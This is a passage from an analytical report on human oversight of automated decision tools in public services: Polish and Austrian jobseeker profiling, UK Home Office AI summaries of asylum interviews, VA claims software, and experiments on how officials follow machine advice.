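Both reasons concern the clerk's working conditions rather than trust in the computer. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, supports this reading. It argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's mental tendency to rely too much on machines and neglected the policies and organisations they work under.

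The very low override figure leaves out one way clerks could use judgment. Clerks entered the answers themselves, so one who knew roughly how the points worked could choose the answer that led to the right profile without recording an override. The man in the village might get into the second profile that way, but only if his clerk was sympathetic and understood the scoring, and his file would then contain false information.

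### The ruling that ended Polish profiling

Poland's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, objected in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that the 2014 amendment allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) because a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, specified which data job centres would collect for profiling. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019.

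Parliament could in principle have copied the questionnaire into a statute and continued profiling, because the ruling did not depend on whether the scoring was accurate or whether clerks really checked it. The judgment was still useful to unemployed people, because a government that has to put 22 possible obstacles and their points before parliament must be ready to defend each of them.

### The Austrian employment service's model

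Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on AMAS (the German acronym for "labour market opportunities assistance system"). The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, lists the inputs as age group, sex, group of countries by citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered. It also lists excluded factors, including motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

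From these data the model calculated an "integration chance", the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study that tested the model on data from Vienna, explains that it made two forecasts:

| Forecast | What counts as success | How the AMS used it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months | A chance above 66% put the person in the high group |
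| Long-term | 180 days of unsubsidised work within 24 months | A chance below 25% put the person in the low group |

Everyone else went into the middle group, which was to receive the most support. The high group would get quick job placement. The low group could still use 90 to 95 percent of the service's support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. These limits were much milder than in Poland, where the third profile excluded people from most programmes.

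The AMS reported that roughly 80 to 85 percent of the forecasts were correct, a figure that *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) discusses in its analysis of the model's documentation. This figure is hard to judge without a comparison. If 80 percent of a group do not find enough work, a program that predicts failure for everybody in it is also right 80 percent of the time. A more useful comparison would be with the forecasts advisers make without the model.

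Allhutter and colleagues also pointed out that being a woman, being over 50 and having a health impairment each lowered a person's score in the published formula. The formula may well have described the labour market correctly, since employers do treat these people worse. But when an agency uses the score to decide who gets a costly course, people whom employers have turned away may also lose training that could have helped them.

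### The case for targeting, and its weak point

The AMS had a reasonable defence. No employment service can send everybody on a skilled-worker course, and without a model each adviser would choose people by instinct. The Austrian law on the employment service also requires thrift, economy and fitness for purpose, which is a vague efficiency mandate with no numerical target. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the tool was meant to bring help to people much faster and get more of them into work. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* describes a further aim of letting staff assess people in the shortest possible time and so handle more cases.

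The same law requires the AMS to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment. Saving money can conflict with helping the worst-off, and the law leaves the AMS to weigh the two. The AMS did much of that weighing when it set the lower limit at 25 percent for the whole country, before any adviser met a client.

The reason for favouring the middle group is that people with good prospects will find work anyway, and people with very poor prospects will not find it even with help. But the model estimated only how likely a person was to find work, and the service needed to know how much a course would change that. If training raises one person's chance from 20 to 35 percent and another's from 50 to 58 percent, the first gains almost twice as much, but the model puts the first in the low group and the second in the middle.

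*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation available from the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, tested this assumption. It found that moving resources from people with low prospects to people with medium prospects, as the AMS proposed, did not bring the expected efficiency gains. It also found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for the low group. This weakens the main argument for the scheme more than any error in the scores does, because an adviser could correct a wrong score but not the idea that money spent on the low group was largely wasted. The argument that money must be targeted somehow still stands, but it does not justify moving money away from the low group.

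### Five years in the Austrian courts

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day it was due to become compulsory, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority objected mainly that no law specifically allowed the AMS to profile jobseekers in this way, and that the score amounted to an automated decision, which EU data protection law largely forbids when no person has a real part in it. Internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but the authority thought nobody outside could enforce them. It also argued that interviews had become shorter, so advisers might adopt the score as a matter of routine.

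The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that the employment service's general powers over data were enough to permit the profiling and that the advisers made the decision. The judges said that if advisers adopted the score unthinkingly, that was a separate question about how the service supervised its staff.

The authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. It agreed that the general data powers were sufficient. But two weeks earlier, in a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself be the decision if the person who receives it relies on it decisively. The Austrian judges concluded that this could apply even though an adviser had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that advisers also considered other things, but the score could still determine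 a jobseeker's group. The lower court had not established how advisers used the score, so it had to hold a hearing to find out.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. This time it looked at the working arrangements in detail, as PPC Land reports:

- Advisers interviewed every jobseeker before assessing them, and their training covered factors missing from the model, such as debts and housing.
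- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague in their office to check a doubtful one.
- The software could not overwrite a correction once an adviser had made it.
- Offices tracked corrections, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

The court found that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The Austrian arrangements were better than Poland's because advisers had a duty to depart from the score when it was wrong, whereas it was unusual for a Polish clerk to change a profile.

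However, the court mostly judged the system's design. The AMS never made the system mandatory nationwide, so nobody could observe what advisers would have done after two years of short interviews. The court saw no sign that advisers would ignore their instructions, but the Polish scheme also let clerks make changes.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The ruling came too late for the AMS, which had deleted the system and its data in the autumn of 2020 because of the ban and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* quotes Kopf as saying that the service will not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.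 A future tool could rely on the ruling only if its advisers had similar freedom, and an AI model may be harder to explain to them than a formula with ten inputs.

### What override rates can prove

A very low override rate may mean either that the software is accurate or that staff have stopped checking. The Polish figure alone cannot show which, but it does limit the share of mistakes that clerks can have corrected. The table shows this limit for different error rates, assuming that clerks change 1 percent of all profiles and that every change corrects a mistake. The error rate is the share of profiles that a careful clerk with enough time would have found wrong.

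| Profiles that are wrong | Largest share of mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| 1% | All |
| 5% | One in 5 |
| 15% | One in 15 |
| 30% | One in 30 |

An override rate below 1 percent is therefore good news only if the profiles were right more than 99 percent of the time, and the Polish ones almost certainly were not. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a method for measuring traits such as attitudes. The designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their assumptions rather than the results of their analysis. Together with the interview findings on time and fear, this is strong evidence that the Polish override did not work as a safeguard.

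The same reasoning needs more care in Austria. Even if 15 to 20 percent of forecasts were wrong, a diligent adviser would not necessarily have changed that many, because some mistakes are impossible to foresee. Among people whose true chance of finding work is 20 percent, one in five will find it, and neither the model nor the adviser can tell in advance who that will be. Advisers can only be expected to catch a mistake when they learn something in the interview that the model lacks, such as a job offer that starts next month or a drinking problem. Nobody knows how common these cases are, so the appropriate override rate is also unknown.

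A high override rate would not settle the question either. Advisers who often overrule the score may be using their knowledge of the person, or they may be moving people they like into the group that gets the courses. Setting a minimum rate would not help, because an adviser who has to change five profiles a month will change five, probably those that are easiest to explain.

A better test is to have a second clerk, with time and without seeing the score, decide a random sample of cases again. With 400 cases and a disagreement rate of 15 percent, the result would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Because people also disagree with each other, two clerks should decide the same cases without the software. If they differ on 15 percent of cases, the software is no further from human judgment than one clerk is from another. If they differ on only 3 percent while clerks using the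 software hardly ever change its results, the software is making decisions that careful people would not make, and the clerks' power to override it is not preventing them. The check would take a few hundred hours of staff time, which is little for a national employment service, but efficiency mandates tend to remove this kind of time.

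## Asylum decisions in Britain and veterans' claims in the United States

In the Polish and Austrian job centres, software assigned each jobseeker a group or a score, and a clerk who had met the person could change it. In Britain, generative AI now writes part of what asylum officials read before they decide a claim. One tool summarises the applicant's interview, and another answers questions about conditions in the country the applicant fled. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to search veterans' records for evidence about disability claims. In both services a person signs the decision, but backlog targets and staff numbers largely determine how long that person has to read the file.

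### The pledge to clear the older backlog

In December 2022 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear the "legacy backlog" of asylum claims by the end of 2023. These were claims made before 28 June 2022, when new legislation took effect. He also promised to double the number of decision-makers to 2,500 and triple their output. By February 2023 a record 139,000 people were waiting for a first decision, and hotels for asylum seekers cost the government more than £6 million a day.

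*An inspection of asylum casework* (Neal, 2024), by the then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes how the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tried to keep these promises. The ministry split its nine-week training course so that recruits could start work after learning either to interview applicants or to write decisions. For five nationalities that almost always received asylum, officials could decide from a questionnaire without an interview. From March 2023 staff had individual targets again, and managers expected them to finish a straightforward interview within two hours. The average number of interviews and decisions combined that each decision-maker completed rose from four a month to ten.

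By the end of November 2023 the older queue had shrunk by 82 percent, to 18,366 claims, and the ministry soon announced that it had cleared the backlog. Part of the fall came from withdrawn claims, which the ministry counted as outcomes and which made up 22 percent of all decisions after June 2022. Staff formally checked the quality of only one of these withdrawals, and throughout 2023 the ministry missed its target of checking a random 3.5 percent of all decisions. Some applicants lost their claims for not returning a questionnaire that, according to their representatives, had never reached them. Michigan's unemployment agency had treated unreturned forms in much the same way, although it used a computer rather than officials to draw the conclusion. Meanwhile the queue of newer claims had grown to 91,000.

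Neal thought the pledge had some benefits. It brought money and staff that the Home Office had not found for itself, and more than 13,000 adults with strong claims received asylum through the quicker process. In its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024), the Home Office maintained that it had sped up the work while protecting the integrity of the system, but its own checks could not have shown this because it had cut back on them to save time.

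### Decision quality after the deadline

The pressure continued after the deadline and a change of government. In December 2024 ministers committed to clearing the whole backlog and ending the use of hotels, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). Managers aimed to get the queue below 50,000 claims and did so in November 2025.

Neal's successor but one, John Tuckett, looked at what had happened to the decisions. The Home Office scores a sample of them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 is satisfactory, 3 and 4 mean that the decision contains serious errors but the outcome is probably correct, and most decisions that score 5 are probably wrong. The target is for 75 percent to be satisfactory. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, gives these results for adult claims:

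| Period | Satisfactory | Serious errors, outcome correct | Unsatisfactory and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The Home Office calculated 62 percent for the last period instead of 54, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. By either figure, quality has improved since the year of the pledge but is still well below the target. It was better between July 2019 and December 2020, when the Home Office met the target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Tuckett called the current level unacceptable, according to EIN, a British immigration law news service.

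Time is probably a large part of the explanation. In the inspection covering 2020 and 2021, interviews had no time limit and 2.1 percent of applicants needed another interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7 percent did. Tuckett's inspectors found officials who asked applicants to keep their answers short and did not explore important facts. The Home Office points out that since November 2024 officials may take up to three hours where necessary, and that the average interview lasts two hours and one minute. But in the staff survey accompanying Tuckett's inspection, 77 percent of decision-makers disagreed that two hours was enough. In the same survey, 84 percent thought senior managers put quantity first and 2 percent thought they put quality first.

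The ministry had also hired more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job needs. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months. Retention seems to have improved since then. Ridley (2026), in *Letter from the Second Permanent Secretary at the Home Office*, gives an annual attrition rate of 22 percent for 2025, compared with the inspectors' figure of 42 percent for the earlier period.

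Hurried decisions can also err in the applicant's favour. A Home Office team rechecked 47 decisions to grant asylum in the late summer of 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence and were likely to be incorrect. Judges allowed 39.5 percent of the 14,117 appeals against refusals that they decided in 2025, according to the *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*, published by the European refugee organisation ECRE. Many other appeals ended because the Home Office withdrew its refusal. An appeal can succeed on new evidence, so these figures do not measure error exactly.

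Very little of this has to do with AI, since quality was at its worst in 2023 and early 2024, before the ministry piloted its tools. The record still matters for judging those tools, because any finding that they left quality unchanged is relative to officials who were already making serious errors in about half their decisions.

### What the two asylum tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. When an official types a question into the Asylum Policy Search tool, it finds and summarises passages from the ministry's country notes, which describe, for instance, how a government treats its opponents. Those notes already condense many outside reports, so the official gets a summary of a summary. Both tools use a large language model, software that generates text by predicting what comes next.

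The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of both tools, each with a comparison group that did not use the tool.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
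| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would go on using it | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists, the experienced staff who advise decision-makers, read every interview summary before anyone used it. They removed from the pilot the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had information missing. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them. Some complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, a feature the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple.

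The ministry also scored a sample of decisions from each group and found about the same proportion satisfactory with and without the tools, but it did not report the sample sizes. Participants reported the data on their own work, and the ministry chose the units because they were available, not because they were typical. It acknowledged all this, called for the limitations to be fixed before a full rollout, and recommended a larger evaluation afterwards.

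The finding on quality applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved, so it does not show what happens when officials also receive the faulty ones. The reported saving of 23 minutes is in the time decision-makers spend reviewing transcripts, and the evaluation does not subtract the time specialists spent checking the summaries.

### How little time the tools save

Together the two tools save about an hour a case. That hour could help an applicant if the official spent it on a difficult part of the claim, but it would do little to reduce the backlog. Across a queue of 50,000 claims, the saving is 50,000 hours, or the work of about 31 full-time officials for a year. The Home Office would have gained more by persuading 40 of the 882 officials who left to stay another year.

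There is no sign that managers meant officials to spend the hour saved on harder cases, as Goldsmith and Yang hoped AI would allow. The search tool had reached every unit by July 2025, and that month the ministry raised its productivity targets. Tuckett does not link the two events, and a later time-and-motion study supported the new targets.

Some officials chose their own AI tools. Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the survey in the summer of 2025, 95 had used the search tool and 38 had used other AI tools in interviews or decisions. The ministry bans Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, from this work, but the inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. No target required officials to use these tools, and some of the 38 may have used them for something harmless. But an official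 who pastes a refusal into ChatGPT delegates more than the ministry allows, and nobody checks the result unless a manager happens to notice.

### The tools in daily use

The summary tool followed in April 2026, though a minister told parliament on 28 April that it was not yet fully operational. The best evidence on its performance comes from the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended, and from documents that the group and two members of parliament obtained. According to the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, Home Office specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July.

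Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 live summaries (22 percent) failed the ministry's checks. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28 percent, clearly above the pilot's 9 percent. But they may have picked summaries that looked doubtful. They may also have applied a stricter test than in the pilot, which cannot be checked because the ministry has not published the marking form.

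Even if the failure rate had stayed at 9 percent, officials would be worse protected than in the pilot, when a specialist removed faulty summaries and the decision-maker provided a second check. Now the decision-maker usually provides the only check. A member of parliament asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a written answer titled *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that the tool was only an aid and that officials must read all the evidence and case notes for the claim.

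If officials read the whole transcript, a faulty summary should do little damage. But officials with summaries spent about 49 minutes reviewing transcripts, while the comparison group spent roughly 72. An official who still reads everything can save time only by reading faster or by not going back to the transcript later. Not going back is quite plausible, because 73 percent of respondents to the staff survey said their unit often or always used a model in which the official who interviews an applicant also decides the claim, and some pilot users described the summary as a refresher. An official who conducted the interview a week earlier may well notice if the summary leaves out the main point. The risk of missing the omission is greater when the interviewer has left and a colleague takes over the file.

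Suppose an applicant says on page 12 of the transcript that the police held him overnight in March, and on page 31 that they held him for a week in September. The summary merges the two into one arrest in September. The new official remembers that an earlier form mentioned March, concludes that the applicant has changed his story, and refuses him for lack of credibility. The summary reads well, so nothing prompts the official to go back to page 12. A page reference beside each statement would make the mistake easy to find.

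Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for parliament, that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original documents. This does not contradict the minister, since an official can read every document without comparing it line by line with the summary. Researchers have run experiments on how well people notice a machine's errors when they are short of time.

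Applicants may correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but they cannot catch mistakes in the AI summary because they cannot see it, and the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI. According to EIN, a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, especially the failure to inform applicants.

The ministry has released little else. It has not published the prompt, the standing instruction that determines what the model puts in a summary, and neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms. In *Asylum*, an answer from another minister, Tapp (2026) could not confirm that the department would publish its data protection assessments. The Open Rights Group has since received them, but only in redacted form. The prompt matters because it guides choices that an official once made.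 If the instruction is to give the main reasons the applicant fears return, the model has to decide which reasons are the main ones.

The ministry has some safeguards. The Home Office's *Asylum*, also a written answer to parliament, mentions training on the search tool before its rollout, continued testing by specialists and an inbox where staff can report problems, but no standard operating procedure. Norris added that the system logs every question officials put to the tool. Examining these logs could show which officials relied on a wrong answer. In 2025, 138 decision-makers told the inspectors how accurate they found the AI tools they had used. Of these, 72 thought the tools accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral.

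The Open Rights Group describes the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since surpassed several times. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the problem that models trained largely on English-language, Western sources may misread interviews with people from elsewhere, and a newer model might handle that too. But it would not show officials what it had left out unless its designers built that in.

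In October 2026 the borders inspectorate asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the story from *WIRED*. The inspectorate would not confirm that it plans an investigation. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", and that it will publish updated evaluations. An evaluation would be most useful if specialists picked live summaries at random, marked them by the pilot's standard, and checked whether officials had noticed the errors.

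### Disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA pays monthly compensation to veterans whose illness or injury began or got worse during military service. A claims processor usually has to establish that the veteran has the condition, that something in service could have caused it, and that the two are connected. The processor then assigns a rating, in steps of 10 percent, that determines the payment. A veteran's file can hold decades of medical and service records, so much of the work is finding the right pages.

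Automated decision support does part of the search for evidence in veterans' claims. The VA introduced it in December 2021, at first for some claims about high blood pressure. The software collects relevant evidence, such as blood pressure readings, from the department's electronic records and sets it out for the claims processor, who makes the decision.

High blood pressure suits this approach because the rating depends largely on numbers. If the lower of the two figures in a reading is predominantly 100 or more, the rating is at least 10 percent, and if it is predominantly 110 or more, at least 20 percent. A processor can check each reading against a dated entry in the record, though "predominantly" still calls for some judgment. The software can also give a misleading picture even when every number is correct, for example if a private doctor took the highest readings and they never reached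 the department's database. The approach suits other conditions less well, since no reading measures, for example, how badly nightmares affect a veteran's work.

Claims processors work under individual standards for output and accuracy, and the department counts a claim as backlogged once it has been open for more than 125 days. A processor who spends another half hour looking for a private doctor's records finishes less work that counts toward the output standard, although the accuracy standard gives some reason to look. When the software's list appears complete, stopping there is the quickest way to meet the output standard.

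VA officials told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that Democratic members were worried about staffing, and that one of them, Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, said some employees had reported claims technology producing incorrect information. Her remark is second-hand and does not establish how often this happens, but it suggests that some processors still check the software's output against the file, because otherwise they would not have noticed the errors. The officials' assurance leaves open how many processors the department will keep and how many claims each must finish, which will determine whether they can keep checking.

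### What the signing official reads

In both services, the law and the department hold a person responsible for the decision, and software processes the file before that person reviews it. The table compares an asylum claim with a veteran's blood pressure claim.

| | British asylum claim | Veteran's blood pressure claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the software supplies | A newly written account of the interview, and answers about the country | Evidence collected from medical records |
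| What the official must judge | Whether the story is credible and the danger real | Whether the readings meet a threshold and the condition is linked to service |
| Typical hidden mistake | A detail missing, merged or reworded | A record the software did not find |
| How to catch it | Read the transcript against the summary | Look for records outside the department's system |

The asylum official has a harder task than the claims processor. A medical reading of 104 is the same number in the summary and in the veteran's record, but a generated sentence replaces the applicant's words with others. Credibility often depends on small details, which a summary is meant to leave out. An asylum official who conducted the interview herself does know something about the case that did not come from the software, whereas a claims processor who has never met the veteran depends entirely on the file.

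Like the Dutch staff who reviewed the risk model's selections, these officials need the underlying evidence, some idea of how the software handled it, and enough time to compare the two.

### Washington's push for AI and its staff cuts

American claims processors are working through this change while the federal government promotes AI and reduces its workforce. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It kept chief AI officers and special procedures for "high-impact" uses, as The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* explains. But it pressed agencies to move faster and remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and gave them until 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place.

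The memorandum treats a use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights. That definition could cover a tool that prepares a disability claim. An agency could also argue that the software only gathers evidence and that the decision rests on the processor's judgment, which is roughly how the Home Office describes its tools.

Michael Karanicolas, the law professor who wrote the *Regulatory Review* essay, says that early government AI projects suffered from a lack of technical experts, and fears that agencies will now lack subject-matter experts. He accepts that automation is attractive when an agency's duties grow and its budget does not. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute critical of the cuts, goes further in *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025), arguing that software succeeds only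 when experienced staff help fit it into the work. He cites a hospital program for detecting sepsis that at first disrupted clinicians' work and became useful once its designers took account of the staff's supporting labour.

He also cites Indiana, which signed a $1 billion contract to modernise its welfare offices through remote applications. More than a million people lost or were denied benefits, 54 percent more than in the previous comparable period. The state cancelled the contract. Indiana's experience is a warning about replacing local caseworkers and changing the process at the same time, but it is weaker evidence about today's AI, which the state did not have.

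Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable", because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT and security work, not benefit claims. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to run without a person only on well-analysed, closely monitored networks. At the same event, an adviser at the border agency favoured keeping people involved.

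In IT work, an agency can often limit an agent's access so that a mistake does little harm, but a wrongly refused veteran or refugee is harmed as soon as the decision takes effect. Rojas's remark about the shortage of reviewers still applies to these decisions.

### Which of these pressures come from statute

Almost none of the pressure for speed in either service is statutory.

| Pressure | Source | Statute? |
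|---|---|---|
| Clear Britain's older asylum backlog by the end of 2023 | Prime minister's statement, December 2022 | No |
| Individual targets and two-hour interviews | Home Office management | No |
| End the use of asylum hotels | Government commitment, December 2024 | No |
| Decide certain British asylum appeals within 24 weeks | Proposed in 2025 as a change to a bill | Yes, but for appeals, not first decisions |
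| Output standards and the 125-day measure for veterans' claims | Department of Veterans Affairs | No |
| Faster adoption of AI in US agencies | Budget office memorandum, April 2025 | No |
| Federal staff cuts since 2025 | Presidential orders and agency decisions | No |

EIN reported the plan for appeals on the day the Home Office published its AI evaluation. At the time, appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average. A faster tribunal would send badly reasoned refusals back to the Home Office sooner, which could encourage better first decisions or add to officials' work.

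In the United States, claims rose steeply after the PACT Act of 2022 extended benefits to many more veterans exposed to toxic substances in service, which added to the pressure on claims processors. Other laws require the VA to help veterans find evidence for their claims, and to decide for the veteran when the evidence for and against is about equal. A processor who stops at the software's list to meet an output standard may therefore be putting a management target ahead of a legal duty.

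British inspectors have asked for a published service standard for asylum decisions since 2021. The Home Office accepted the idea but has still not set a definite date for introducing one. It told Tuckett's team that ministers' priorities, including the backlog and the hotels, had come first.

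## How officials use machine advice in experiments

When a British asylum decision turns out to be wrong, an inspector usually cannot tell whether an AI summary misled the official or whether the official would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can tell in an experiment, because they know which advice was wrong and can compare people who saw it with people who did not. But participants mostly answer surveys or rework old files, with nobody waiting for money and no manager counting cases. Experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a machine's advice than of how deadlines change their response.

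### Advice that fits what people already think

An official with automation bias accepts a program's errors whether or not they fit her own view of a case, while an official prone to selective adherence accepts the errors that fit her view and catches those that clash with it. Under selective adherence, the official's prejudices and the program's biases can therefore reinforce each other.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands use algorithmic advice, in experiments published in 2023. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. This comparison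 does not show whether participants checked the advice.

The study with 904 participants also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefit scandal and did not find this pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, a later generation of officials may be less careful.

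In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task from police work. The officers read up to three short cases (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose where to go to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of two places, and half the recommendations came with a short explanation. In the robbery case, officers had said beforehand that such robbers nearly always flee along the motorway in fast cars, so a recommendation to wait near the motorway matched their professional judgment and a recommendation of the other place contradicted it.

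Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more on a seven-point scale when it matched their judgment. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the advice by roughly a quarter.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers accept AI advice when it confirms what they already think, rather than following it blindly. The effect is in the direction they describe, but it is modest. Even when the advice went against their judgment, officers rated their trust in it at 4.7 to 5.0 out of 7 on average, above the middle of the scale. The analysis also left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so it compares only two kinds of advice and cannot show how often the AI changed an officer's choice.

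### When overriding the software helps

An official who resists machine advice may correct a mistake or introduce one. Two well-known studies of real decisions in the United States reached different results.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child abuse hotline using a risk score. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm.

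These results can be reconciled. The faulty scores contained large mistakes, which the hotline staff could catch by checking them against the caller's account. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so a judge could improve on it only by using relevant information that it lacked, as the better judges seemed to do. The Austrian employment service trained its advisers on the same principle.

The bail result is a serious objection to encouraging officials to override software more often. If most overrides make decisions worse, a mandate that discourages them could reduce errors overall. But it would also discourage the few people whose corrections are good and remove the check that the hotline staff provided when the tool broke down.

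### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may make it harder to doubt than a score. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how such advice affects 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help families apply for food assistance. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They advise applicants, while the state's eligibility workers decide who qualifies.

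Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's food assistance rules. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors often find in real cases. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had written in advance to control how often they were wrong. The table shows each group's average score.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average score |
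|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped on average, because the questions were hard and many caseworkers did not know the answers. But wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. On 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group, which had no chatbot, answered 38 percent correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group had answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds.

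These figures give a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right to do more good than harm. Across all 35 questions, a right suggestion gained 35 points and a wrong one lost 18, so the chatbot helped on balance if it was right more than about a third of the time. On the easy questions, a right suggestion gained only about 10 points and a wrong one lost about 50, so the chatbot had to be right more than roughly five times out of six. The second estimate is very uncertain because the comparison included only four easy questions. It still suggests that an agency could do harm by showing suggestions on routine matters that its staff already handle well.

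Caseworkers could not tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and that share did not change noticeably with the chatbot's quality. Those who had agreed with it more often on earlier questions were slightly more likely to agree with it on the next one.

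Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they scored only 65 percent on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot scored only three points higher than those with one that was 80 to 93 percent correct, so better software brings less benefit than its accuracy would suggest.

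Participants took about as long with the chatbot as without it, a median of 37 seconds per question compared with 38. The comparison favors the chatbot because in real work a caseworker also has to type a question and often rephrase it. The test was also artificial because participants chose from four or five options and knew that no family would suffer from a mistake. Thirty-seven percent of participants failed a difficult check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully, but the researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers get distracted too.

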